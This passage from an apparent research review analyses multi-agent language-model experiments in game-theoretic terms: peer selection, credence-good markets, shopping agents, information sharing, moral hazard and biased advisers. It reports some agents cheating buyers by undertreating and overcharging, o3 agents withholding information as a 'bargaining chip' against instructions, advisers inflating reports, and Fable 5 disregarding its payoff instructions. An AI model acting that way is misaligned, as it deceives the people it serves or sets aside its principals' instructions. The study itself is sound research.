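The matrix A summarises the situations in which the agent has consulted that peer before, so the bonus is large when the current situation is unfamiliar. If x contained only the constant 1, the bonus would be α/√(1 + n), which shrinks as the number of past consultations n grows, much as the UCB bonus does.

The reward is the average of the revised answer's score and the change in score from the previous answer. An answer that goes from wrong to right earns 1, one that stays right earns 0.5, and one that goes from right to wrong earns −0.5. MACE therefore needs access to the correct answers while it is learning, which many real delegators do not have.

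Choi and colleagues prove that MACE's expected regret over T rounds is at most of order √T log T, so its average regret per round approaches zero. A greedy strategy has no such guarantee. If it tries the peers with competences of 0.6 and 0.5 once each, there is a 20 per cent chance that the better peer fails and the weaker one succeeds, and the strategy then never returns to the better peer. Its expected loss is therefore at least 0.02 in every later round.

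The guarantee for MACE assumes that rewards are a fixed weighted sum of the nine numbers, plus noise, which is doubtful when the peers keep revising their answers. It is also weak for short runs. In one experiment, with four agents and 297 rounds, it limits the loss to about 550 even with α set to 1, but no strategy could lose more than about 446.

The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem. In one, ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B each saw one of ten passages, only two of which helped to answer a question from HotpotQA. In another, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B worked together on mathematics problems (Math500) and GPQA. MACE learned on half of each set of questions, and its weights were frozen for the other half. The experiments compared MACE with picking a random peer, always using a fixed neighbour, and letting the language models choose for themselves. In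 the last case, the models saw the same information as MACE and were told to balance exploration and exploitation.

The table shows the agents' average score after the last round of discussion. The score measures word overlap with the correct answer for HotpotQA and the percentage correct for the other tests.

| How agents chose peers | HotpotQA, learning | HotpotQA, frozen | Math500, learning | Math500, frozen | GPQA, learning | GPQA, frozen |
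|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 39.4 | 34.2 | 64.5 | 68.3 | 54.0 | 57.6 |
| Model told to explore | 28.1 | 30.0 | 61.8 | 60.3 | 43.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed neighbour | 33.7 | 31.7 | 59.9 | 54.2 | 46.0 | 45.2 |
| Random peer | 33.4 | 30.5 | 56.1 | 57.6 | 47.5 | 43.9 |

MACE scored highest in every comparison. Models that chose for themselves did worse than random choice on HotpotQA in both phases and on GPQA during learning, though they beat it on Math500. Repeatedly consulting the same peer hurts performance on HotpotQA because the researchers redistributed the passages for each question. An agent that does this hears about few new passages, while one that chooses at random usually hears about several. Describing the peers in words instead of numbers barely changed the models' scores.

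Some of the apparent failures may have been reasonable choices. On GPQA, GPT-5 consulted Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 rounds. Qwen was the most accurate of GPT-5's three peers before any discussion, answering correctly 35 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for Llama and 10 per cent for Mistral. Choi and colleagues attribute GPT-5's choice to an arbitrary early preference, but Qwen's higher accuracy could also explain it.

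An algorithm does not help if it fails to explore. Without its exploration bonus, MACE scored 26.6 on HotpotQA during learning and 24.1 with frozen weights, worse than random choice in both phases. UCB, which explores but does not use information about the situation, scored 36.2 and 29.2.

Choi and colleagues also ran GPQA with a stronger group of GPT-5, GPT-4, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano. MACE and the models that chose for themselves now had similar regret, although MACE's final accuracy in the frozen phase was still higher, at 76.5 per cent compared with 72.2 per cent. The four models were closer in ability, so choosing the wrong one mattered less. The smaller gap in regret is therefore not evidence that the newer models explore better.

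### Buying from sellers that know more

The buyer of a *credence good*, such as a car repair, may not know even afterwards how much work was necessary, whereas a delegator in a bandit problem can see whether a peer succeeded. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, built markets for such goods in which GPT-5.1 played four experts and four buyers.

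A buyer has a big problem or a small one, each with probability 0.5, and only the experts can tell which. A basic treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems. A full treatment costs 6 and solves both. Each expert posts a price for each treatment, and the buyer hires one expert or stays out and receives 1.6. A buyer who hires an expert pays even if the treatment fails, and gets a value of 10 if it solves the problem.

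In one version of the market, experts must charge for the treatment they give. A buyer can then predict what an expert will do from the *markup* on each treatment, which is its price minus its cost. If the basic treatment is priced at 3 and the full one at 7, the expert makes 1 on either and has no reason to choose the wrong one. At prices of 4 and 7, the expert makes 2 on the basic treatment and 1 on the full one, so a self-interested expert always gives the basic treatment. That treatment solves half of all problems, so the buyer gets an average of 5 − 4 = 1, less than the 1.6 from staying out.

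Erlei and Meub ran 50 single-round markets with each of four instructions to the experts, which led to different prices.

| Experts' instruction | Average prices | Markups | Buyer's payoff if treatment is always basic | Buyer's payoff if treatment is honest | Buyers who hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the joint payoff | 2 and 3 | 0 and −3 | 3 | 7.5 | all |
| None | 4 and 7 | 2 and 1 | 1 | 4.5 | all |
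| Maximise own payoff | 5 and 9 | 3 and 3 | 0 | 3 | none |
| Care only about fairness | 6 and 8 | 4 and 2 | −1 | 3 | none |

Buyers hired experts when prices were low and stayed out when they were high, whatever the markups. At prices of 4 and 7, hiring was a mistake because the experts mostly undertreated. At prices of 5 and 9, the standard theory recommends hiring because it assumes that an expert with equal markups is honest. But the GPT-5.1 experts with those prices planned widespread undertreatment, so buyers did better to stay out. Experts told to care about fairness were mostly honest, and buyers lost about 1.4 each by not hiring them.

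Under liability rules, which oblige experts to solve the buyer's problem, every buyer hired an expert, and the experts could cheat only by overcharging or by giving the full treatment for a small problem. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) also found that every buyer hired an expert under liability rules in an earlier simulation.

Buyers did not learn to avoid dishonest experts over sixteen rounds. In markets with no rules about treatment or billing, prices fell and nearly all buyers were hiring by round four. Experts told to maximise their own payoff still gave the basic treatment for almost every big problem and charged the higher price. Buyers paid about 4 on average, so hiring was worth about 1, and they would have done better by staying out. Where experts had to charge for the treatment they gave, competition lowered the average price to about 2.7. Hiring at that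 price is worth 2.3, so a buyer who looks only at the price is still right to hire, even though the experts are no more honest.

Erlei and Meub also report that, in the markets without rules, buyers' total income fell from 160 to 55 when they could recognise individual experts. They could have earned 102 by staying out of the market. The fall may be due more to luck than to reputation. Prices and undertreatment were nearly the same in both versions, but the published payoffs imply that the basic treatment solved about 69 per cent of problems when buyers could not recognise experts and 48 per cent when they could. Half of all problems should have been small enough for the basic treatment to solve.

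The same difficulty affects the comparison with people. When experts had to charge for the treatment they gave, the share of possible gains achieved rose from 13 to 34 per cent for human participants but fell from 47 to 9 per cent for GPT-5.1 with no stated objective. If exactly half the problems had been small, the same behaviour by GPT-5.1 would have produced a rise from about 25 to 31 per cent.

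### Choosing among offers

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied a larger market, in which buyers' agents had to find suitable sellers before choosing one. Up to 100 of these agents searched among 300 simulated businesses, such as restaurants, messaged them and paid for an order. Each agent's goal was to find the lowest-priced order that included every item its buyer requested, from a business that offered every requested amenity. The buyer gained nothing if any item or amenity was missing.

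When the assistants received the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain for customers. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and longer lists of results lowered the total further. Increasing the list from 3 businesses to 100 reduced customers' gains by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many were listed. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve its choices.

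One likely reason is that assistants tended to accept the first proposal they received. Depending on the model and the market, they chose the first proposal 60 to 100 per cent of the time and the third almost never. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the first proposal. The order of businesses in the search results affected the leading models' choices much less.

Accepting the first offer is a mistake only if a later one is likely to be better and the buyer loses little by waiting. If three sellers' prices are spread evenly between 8 and 12, the first offer averages 10 and the lowest of the three averages 9, so a buyer who never waits overpays by 1 on average. If the offers are identical, the buyer loses nothing. The rate at which agents take the first offer therefore doesn't measure how much they lose by doing so. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this habit becomes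 harmful when the list of results is long, because early proposals are then more likely to come from unsuitable businesses.

One way to measure the cost of such a habit is to make the favoured option steadily worse until the agent abandons it. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) did this for sales phrases such as "Only a few left in stock", using GPT-4o and six other mostly older models. At equal prices, six of the phrases each led agents to choose the product carrying it at least 95 per cent of the time. But the price premium at which agents chose that product only half the time ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 per cent, so phrases that had looked equally persuasive could cost a buyer very different amounts.

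Newer models do respond to real differences when they see all the options together. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose hotels and swapped the order of the options. Five small models, including Llama 3.1 8B, picked the first hotel at least 88 per cent of the time. The other 23, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, followed the order less rigidly, and nearly all of them responded to price. Order seems to matter more when the options are otherwise similar. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), where agents chose between software tools with identical descriptions, being listed first raised a tool's share by about 72 percentage points, although Claude favoured the second position. Neither study tests what an agent does when one offer arrives before the others, so it is unclear whether newer models would wait for the rest.

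Training may teach an agent to compare offers before committing. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a seller's agent that faced three buyers with opening bids between $9.00 and $10.50. Before training, it pursued the highest bidder and ignored the other two, one of which had a much larger budget. After reinforcement learning, it first quoted its list price of $34.99 to all three buyers. One raised its bid from $10.45 to $18.00 and eventually to $32.50. The trained agent captured 84.7 per cent of the available gains, compared with 1.5 per cent for the untrained one, but each figure comes from a single negotiation.

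## Sharing information when it helps the whole group

In AgentSociety, an agent discloses information to win votes, and in the Confidence Game it exaggerates to earn a fee. Some groups of language-model agents fail to share information even when every agent has instructions to help the group and none gains by withholding it. Other groups share readily until their agents have to give something up to get the information.

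### Sharing that costs the sender nothing

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, simulated a company staffed by ten copies of the same model. The company has 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and each agent starts with its own set. Each agent always has two open tasks, and each task requires four specific pieces. An agent earns $10,000 for each task it completes, and then receives a new one. A run lasts 20 rounds.

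A public directory lists who holds each piece of information. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, answer requests and submit tasks any number of times for free. An agent that sends a piece keeps a copy. An agent can also send a false value, which halves the recipient's revenue from the task but costs the sender nothing. The prompt tells every agent to maximise the system's overall revenue and to cooperate with the others.

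The best plan for the group is to request every missing piece from everyone who holds it, answer every request truthfully, and submit each task as soon as it is ready. Each task then takes two rounds, one to request the pieces and one to submit, so ten agents with two tasks each should finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A program that followed this plan averaged 204 tasks, which is the perfect-play baseline. The average was slightly above the estimate because copies of the pieces spread over time, so agents had less to request.

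None of the eight models came close to 204. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 161 tasks, while o3 completed only 34, a third as many as the smaller o3-mini. Yadav and colleagues conclude that capability does not predict cooperation, because the correlation between the number of tasks a model completed and its score on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, was only 0.16. With only eight models, however, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, which is too wide to rule out a strong relationship.

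### Telling incompetence from unwillingness

A group may complete few tasks because its agents don't request the information they need, or because they don't send what others request. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues had software handle one side of the exchange. In one version, the software requested every missing piece of information for the agents, and the agents decided whether to send it. In the other, the software truthfully answered every request, and the agents decided what to request. In both versions, the agents still had to submit their own tasks. The table shows the number of tasks completed as a percentage of the number completed under perfect play.

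| Model | Agents do everything | Software requests | Software answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

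o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash show the contrast most clearly. When software answered requests, o3 rose from 17 to 95 per cent, so it could request pieces and submit tasks almost perfectly. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved only when software made the requests, so its agents sent pieces readily but were poor at asking for them. GPT-4.1-mini did badly in every version.

Yadav and colleagues also class o3-mini and GPT-5-mini as unwilling to cooperate, but these models' results are harder to explain. Both did much worse when software made the requests than when they made their own. Unwillingness alone should not have this effect, because the agents could withhold information just as freely when they made their own requests. The o3-mini agents still answered 76.5 per cent of requests truthfully, but they submitted only 60.7 per cent of the tasks for which they had every piece, down from 95.4 per cent. The many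 automatic requests may have distracted them from their own tasks, in which case Yadav and colleagues mistook a lack of competence for unwillingness to cooperate.

The agents' notes support this distinction. The prompt required each agent to explain its strategy in a private note at every turn. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these notes for phrases such as "bargaining chip". They found explicit withholding or bargaining in 39.3 per cent of o3's notes, 8.1 per cent of GPT-5-mini's, 0.1 per cent of o3-mini's, and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's.

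Even o3's withholding may have come partly from a misunderstanding. One of its notes reads "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need", although agents keep every piece they send. The published prompt tells agents to "transfer" pieces and does not mention that the sender keeps a copy. An agent could have discovered this by checking its list of pieces after sending one, but until then it had some reason to think that it would lose any piece it shared.

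### Withholding can be a best response

Suppose agent A holds the last piece that agent B needs. B earns $10,000 if A sends it and nothing if A withholds it. A earns nothing either way, so both actions have zero regret in terms of A's own revenue, and withholding is as much a best response as sending. But A was instructed to maximise the group's revenue, and by that measure withholding has a regret of $10,000 if B can't get the piece elsewhere. The failures in this experiment are therefore departures from the instructed objective, but not necessarily from self-interested best response.

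Whether A shares information has no effect on its own revenue only if the choice doesn't change how others treat A later. Some agents proposed swaps, and with such a partner, an agent may earn more by holding a piece back until it gets one in return. It may earn more by sending first if its partner rewards generosity. The other nine agents were copies of the same model, so a model inclined to bargain also faced partners inclined to bargain.

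### A bonus, a protocol and less information

Yadav and colleagues tried three changes to the original setup. The first paid the sender $1,000 for each piece of information it truthfully shared, so even a self-interested agent should share. The second added a short protocol to the prompt, telling agents to request everything they need, send what others request, and submit tasks immediately. The third hid the board that showed every agent's revenue. The table gives the average number of tasks completed.

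| Model | Original | Bonus | Protocol | Hidden revenues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 163 | 165 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 126 | 140 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 123 | 129 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 137 | 166 | 118 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 137 | 157 | 117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 68 | 75 | 64 |
| o3 | 34 | 100 | 63 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 14 | 19 | 25 |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, and the protocol doubled GPT-5-mini's. Yadav and colleagues describe the bonus as a remedy for unwilling models and the protocol as one for incompetent models. But GPT-5-mini was already competent enough to reach 95 per cent of perfect play when software answered requests. The protocol also tells agents to send what others ask for, so it may have helped GPT-5-mini by making it more willing to share. GPT-5-mini answered 62 per cent of requests truthfully with the protocol,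 up from 45 per cent without it, and the bonus produced about the same increase.

DeepSeek-R1's gains may partly reflect a starting score that was low by chance. Without any of the three changes, it completed 46 per cent of the perfect-play total in the original 20-round runs, but 76 per cent in 10-round runs and 68 per cent in 30-round runs.

Hiding revenues helped GPT-5-mini, o3-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, an improvement that Yadav and colleagues attribute to less competition between agents. But the change also removed public system messages and each agent's record of its past notes, so the improvement could have another cause. Claude Sonnet 4's output fell by 15 per cent under the same change, although the confidence intervals overlap.

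Information about peers has mixed effects in other games too. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten identical agents play repeated group games and varied which agents could see one another's past actions. More information tended to help, or at least do no harm, when individual and group interests broadly agreed. In a public-goods game, everyone benefits from contributions, but each agent gains by leaving the contributing to others. The group did best in this game when agents could not see one another's past actions, because selfish behaviour spread among agents that could observe it.

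### Willing agents can still fail to share

All eight models in the company experiment date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested some later models in a setting where withholding information has no benefit. They split each of 32 simple puzzles between two copies of a model and compared the pair's score with that of one copy that saw the whole puzzle. All eleven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored lower in pairs. The weakest models' success rates fell by about half, and more capable models lost less.

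The pairs that failed often invented facts that neither agent had seen, did not ask for missing facts, did not combine what they knew, or accepted an answer without checking it. The agents had no separate revenues to compare or protect. This may be why capability helped here even though it did not clearly help in the simulated company.

A truthful message can also leave out what the recipient needs. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, describe one agent that knows which type of connector a customer ordered and another that knows which type the customer received. If there are two equally likely types, each agent can honestly report only a 50 per cent chance that they match. To find out whether they do, the agents need to share the types rather than these probabilities. In a more complex version with 60 cases, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers,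 while passing on the product details gave all 60.

An agent can also answer incorrectly after receiving the right information. When Chu and Shen gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete 1,024-entry table in a compressed format, the model found the correct entry in 22 of 25 cases. It got all 25 right when it could write a longer chain of reasoning before answering. An experimenter who saw only the three wrong answers might have wrongly blamed the agent that sent the table.

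### Paying to find something out for someone else

An agent has less reason to share information when learning it takes effort and mainly benefits another agent. Economists call this problem *moral hazard* if others cannot see whether the agent made the effort, as with the gold miner on a fixed wage. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) turns the problem into a text game.

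Each agent has a case with several options of known value, one of which is secretly unsafe. In one example, agent 1's options are worth 13, 8, 6 and 2, and the one worth 13 is unsafe, so the correct choice is 8. Agent 1 cannot find this out for itself, but agent 2 can pay for a query that reveals the unsafe option, then post an anonymous warning on a shared board. Agent 1 can do the same for agent 2. In larger groups the agents form a ring, and each can investigate only the next agent's case.

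Instead of querying, an agent can answer an easy question about its own case. In the main version of the game, a correct answer to this local question earns 0.35, a correct final choice earns 0.15, and each agent earns another 0.50 if everyone's final choice is correct. An agent that queries gives up 0.45 in total, which combines a 0.10 deduction for the query with the 0.35 it could have earned on the local question.

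To find out when this price is worth paying, Malenfant fixed the partner's behaviour and varied how the two agents divided the team reward. The scripted partner always queried, warned truthfully and acted on any warning it received. The model under test could therefore count on making its own final choice correctly, but the team succeeded only if it queried too. If α is its share of the total team reward, its payoffs are

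querying: 0.15 + nαwₜ − k

answering locally: 0.15 + wₗ

Here n is the number of agents, wₜ is the team reward per agent, k is the query cost and wₗ is the reward for the local question. The 0.15 is the same in both cases, so querying is a best response when nαwₜ is at least wₗ + k, which means that α must be at least

α\* = (wₗ + k) / (nwₜ)

With two agents, this boundary is (0.35 + 0.10) / (2 × 0.50) = 0.45. An agent that receives half of the team reward earns 0.55 by querying and 0.50 by answering locally. If its share falls to 0.40, querying earns only 0.45, so it does better by answering locally. Its query would still raise the pair's combined payoff from 0.40 to 1.10, however the two agents divide the team reward.

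### What models did at the boundary

Malenfant tested five models on 3,015 decisions each, with query costs from 0 to 0.40 and the full range of shares. The prompt included the payoff of each action and an instruction to maximise the model's own payoff. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which each model queried. The first three columns cover cases where the model's share was just below, exactly at or just above the boundary.

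| Model | 0.05 below | At the boundary | 0.05 above | All cases below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 68.9% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.0% | 2.7% | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 46.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 66.9% | 79.3% | 99.3% | 70.2% |
| Fable 5 | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Nemotron-3 Ultra played a best response almost every time. They differed greatly at the boundary, but both actions have the same payoff there, so either is a best response. Their behavior at the boundary also explains most of the small errors that Malenfant reports in their switching points, 0.013 for Sol and 0.024 for Nemotron. He estimated these points by interpolating between shares 0.05 apart, so a model that always answers locally when the payoffs are tied appears to switch about 0.025 too late.

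Claude Opus 4.8 also seems to switch near the boundary, but it queried more often further below the boundary than just below it, even though querying reduced its payoff more there. The estimated switching point, which was off by only 0.030, does not reflect this.

Fable 5 queried almost every time, whatever its share. It answered every test question about the payoffs correctly, so misunderstanding them does not explain its choices. In its stated reasons, it typically acknowledged the loss and refused to put the other agent's case at risk "for a tiny private gain". Muse Spark 1.1 gave similar reasons for many of its unprofitable queries. Both models departed from the best response to the payoffs they were told to maximise, and the two agents together gained as a result.

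### When the partner is free to choose

In the full game, whether an agent should query depends on what it expects its partner to do. The next table shows the agent's payoff when the agents share the team reward equally, the query cost is 0.10, and every query leads to a warning that the other agent uses.

| | Partner queries | Partner answers locally |
|---|---|---|
| Agent queries | 0.55 | −0.10 |
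| Agent answers locally | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Both agents querying is an equilibrium, and so is neither querying. An agent that queries gains 0.05 if its partner also queries but loses 0.45 if its partner does not. Querying is therefore a best response only if the agent thinks its partner is at least 90 per cent likely to query. A cautious agent could reasonably decline to query, even though both agents would be better off if both queried.

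Raising the query cost to 0.20 makes answering locally a dominant strategy, because each agent earns more by not querying, whatever its partner does. Yet two agents that both query earn 0.45 each, compared with 0.35 if neither does. GPT-5.6 Sol still queried 77.8 per cent of the time at this cost, and Claude Opus 4.8 queried 53.3 per cent of the time. Sol's rate fell to 4.4 per cent only at a cost of 0.40, where two agents that both query earn less than two that both answer locally.

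Sol therefore followed its private payoff exactly in the scripted test but often acted against it in the full game. It may have aimed for the pair's joint reward when no prompt stated which action would earn it more. Malenfant scores the full game by the average reward of all agents, and by that measure joint querying is worthwhile up to a cost of 0.30.

Larger groups make cooperation riskier because everyone can lose the team reward if one agent doesn't query. In groups of ten, Sol queried 96 per cent of the time when a query cost 0.10. If the agents' choices are independent, the chance that all nine others query is 69 per cent, below the 90 per cent needed to make querying a best response. An individual agent would have earned about 0.10 more on average by answering locally. Yet the agents averaged about 0.41 each, more than the 0.35 they would have earned if none had queried. Claude Opus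 4.8 moved closer to self-interested play, with its query rate falling from 90 per cent in pairs to 15 per cent in groups of ten.

The value of a query also depends on what an agent can work out without one. In the standard game, the unsafe option always has the highest value, although the prompt does not reveal this. When Malenfant used GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites a prompt to raise a model's score, Muse Spark 1.1 discovered the pattern. Its team success rose from 22 to 100 per cent, while its query rate fell from 51 to 0.3 per cent. Not querying had become the best response, because an agent that knows the pattern can answer the local question and still choose correctly, which earns 1.00 instead of 0.55. When Malenfant made the lowest-valued option unsafe instead, teams using the same prompts never succeeded.

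He then designed a prompt optimiser called CREDIT, which trains on cases that look identical but have different unsafe options. With the resulting prompts, Muse and Claude Opus 4.8 queried every time and always succeeded, whichever option was unsafe. But when the lowest-valued option was unsafe, an agent could choose the highest-valued one without querying, and the query it paid for improved the result in only 7 per cent of Muse's cases and none of Opus's.

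### What incentives and instructions can fix

Payment works best on a model that can already do the task and responds to its own payoff, such as o3 in the simulated company and GPT-5.6 Sol in the scripted test. Raising Sol's share of the team reward from none to all raised its query rate from 0 to 100 per cent. The same change added 23 percentage points for Muse Spark 1.1 and only 5 for Fable 5, which would have queried anyway. Responsive models are easier for a designer to steer but riskier if the payments are wrong, because Sol stopped helping as soon as helping reduced its own payoff at all.

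GPT-5-mini's response to the protocol suggests that instructions can be enough to get an agent to share information when its payoff is the same either way. Instructions also helped willing agents communicate. Sun and colleagues closed a substantial part of the performance gap between pairs and single agents by telling the models to ground their claims, ask for missing facts, combine both views and recheck the answer. Instructions had less effect when they conflicted with another goal. Fable 5 disregarded clear instructions to maximise its own payoff when another agent's safety was at stake.

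Neither approach helped much when agents could not carry out the whole exchange. Gemini 2.5 Flash was poor at requesting information, but telling it to request everything it needed raised its output only from 62 to 75 tasks. In Malenfant's full game, increasing the team reward from 0 to 1 raised Fable 5's query rate from 0 to 64 per cent, but its teams never succeeded. Fable 5 often failed to produce a valid action at one of the later stages, and correct warnings led to correct choices in at most 14 per cent of cases.

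Training can also improve one step without improving the next. After Malenfant trained the small model Qwen3-0.6B on examples of successful play, its query rate rose from 0.4 to 74.5 per cent, but information reached the other agent and led to a correct choice only 6 per cent of the time. It may be more effective to have software perform the weak step. When software made requests automatically, Gemini 2.5 Flash's output rose to 176 tasks, more than twice its output with the bonus, the protocol or hidden revenues.

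## Disclosing information when interests conflict

The agents in the simulated company all had instructions to raise the same total, so a truthful answer never worked against the sender's stated goal. When interests conflict, as they do between a buyer and a seller or a client and an adviser on commission, revealing everything may not be a best response, and the recipient has reason to discount what it hears.

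### Why a biased adviser's messages become vague

The standard theory comes from Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. An adviser knows a number ω, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. It might be the share of a client's savings that belongs in a certain fund. The client hears the adviser's message, which is cheap talk, and chooses a share a. The client wants a to equal ω, but the adviser wants it to equal ω + b, where b is the adviser's bias. In the most common version of the model, each loses the square of the distance from its ideal:

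client's loss = (a − ω)²

adviser's loss = (a − ω − b)²

Suppose the bias is 0.12 and the right share is 0.40. If the client believes every report, the adviser does best by reporting 0.52. A client who expects this will subtract 0.12 from every report, but then the adviser does best by reporting 0.64. Exact reports can't be part of an equilibrium, because the adviser would rather send the number that the client takes to mean 0.52 than the one that the client takes to mean 0.40.

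A vaguer message can be. Suppose the adviser says only "low" or "high", with the boundary at t. The client responds to each message by choosing the middle of the interval it describes, which is t/2 for "low" and (1 + t)/2 for "high". An adviser exactly at the boundary must be indifferent between the two messages, so its ideal share, t + b, has to lie midway between the client's two choices:

t + b = ½ × [ t/2 + (1 + t)/2 ]

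This gives t = ½ − 2b. With a bias of 0.12, the boundary is at 0.26 and the client chooses either 0.13 or 0.63. If the right share is 0.20, the adviser would like to exaggerate slightly so that the client chooses 0.32. Saying "low" leads to a choice 0.19 below that and saying "high" leads to one 0.31 above it, so the adviser says "low".

With more than two intervals, each must be longer than the one below it by 4b, and N intervals fit between 0 and 1 only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. A bias of 0.01 allows up to seven intervals, and a bias of 0.12 allows up to two. Once the bias reaches 0.25, only one interval is possible, so the message gives the client no information. An equilibrium in which the client ignores the adviser exists for any bias, so researchers usually use the most informative equilibrium as their benchmark.

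Vagueness hurts the adviser as well as the client. With a bias of 0.12, the adviser's average loss is 0.050 in the two-interval equilibrium, but it would be only 0.014 if the client always knew ω. The adviser would therefore gain from a binding promise to be honest, but without one it prefers to exaggerate once it learns ω.

### Language models as biased advisers

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in the adviser's role. The researchers fixed the design in advance for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B, and later added four reasoning models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K3. Each prompt gave the model the value of ω, its bias and both payoffs, and asked for a single message. The prompts used five levels of bias and three wordings: one that was neutral, one that told the model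 to maximise its own payoff, and one that stressed honesty.

In place of a client, the researchers used a statistical program that learned which value of ω each of a model's messages tended to indicate. The program's estimate served as the client's choice. The researchers divided the range from 0 to 1 into 20 equal bands and measured what fraction of the uncertainty about ω's band each message removed. A score of 1 means the message identifies the band, and 0 means it reveals nothing about the band.

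| Bias | Intervals in equilibrium | Information in equilibrium | Information from the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The averages exclude Llama, which broke the required format in 16.4 per cent of its answers. The other models revealed between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much information as the equilibrium predicts. Bias made them less informative, but by much less than predicted, and telling them to maximise their payoff instead of being honest made almost no difference. People playing such games in laboratories also tend to reveal more than the equilibrium predicts.

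The models typically reported ω plus the bias, so their messages were informative but not literally true. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 per cent of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. If ω is 0.40 and the bias is 0.12, such an adviser reports 0.52. This misleads a client who takes it literally, but a client who knows the pattern can subtract 0.12 to recover ω.

Whether this strategy is a mistake depends on the client. It is a best response to a client who believes every number. If the client always subtracts 0.12, it lowers the adviser's payoff by 0.0144 compared with reporting 0.64. The client in the experiment was a program that adapted to whatever pattern a model's messages followed, so no consistent exaggeration could fool it, and the adviser could do no better than to reveal everything. The models therefore did better by departing from the equilibrium than they would have by following it.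 Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not show what the models would do if vagueness gave them a higher payoff.

Some of the models could describe the equilibrium when the prompt told them how many intervals it has. Gemini 3.5 Flash named the correct interval in 84 to 99 per cent of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 per cent, while the four older models almost never did. The reasoning models may have remembered the formula instead of deriving it, since it is a textbook result. When the prompt gave an impossible number of intervals, only Gemini 3.5 Flash regularly ignored that number and named a correct interval, in 9 to 35 per cent of messages.

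These answers also exposed a scoring error. The original program treated "Interval 7" as the number 7, so it gave GPT-5.5 an information score of 0.17 at a bias of 0.01, even though most of its messages named the right interval. The corrected score was 0.54, close to the equilibrium score of 0.53.

### Selling data about someone else

In a data market, the party that decides how much to disclose may be disclosing someone else's information. *On Three-Layer Data Markets* (Fallah, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) analyses a market in which users give platforms their data in return for a service. The platforms add random noise to the data, then sell it to a buyer at a price they set. Users lose privacy when the buyer receives their data, but more noise reduces the loss.

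Suppose there is one user, one platform and one buyer, and the service is worth 3 to the user. The platform first announces how much detail it will pass on, and the user then decides whether to join.

| Detail passed on | Buyer pays | User's loss of privacy | Does the user join? | Platform earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 1 | yes | 2 |
| Medium | 5 | 2 | yes | 5 |
| Full | 8 | 4 | no | 0 |

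Working backwards from the user's decision shows that the platform's best choice is medium detail. In the resulting equilibrium, every participant plays a best response at every stage of the game. If the platform could secretly change the level of detail after the user had joined, it would share full detail. A user who foresaw this would stay away, and the platform would earn nothing.

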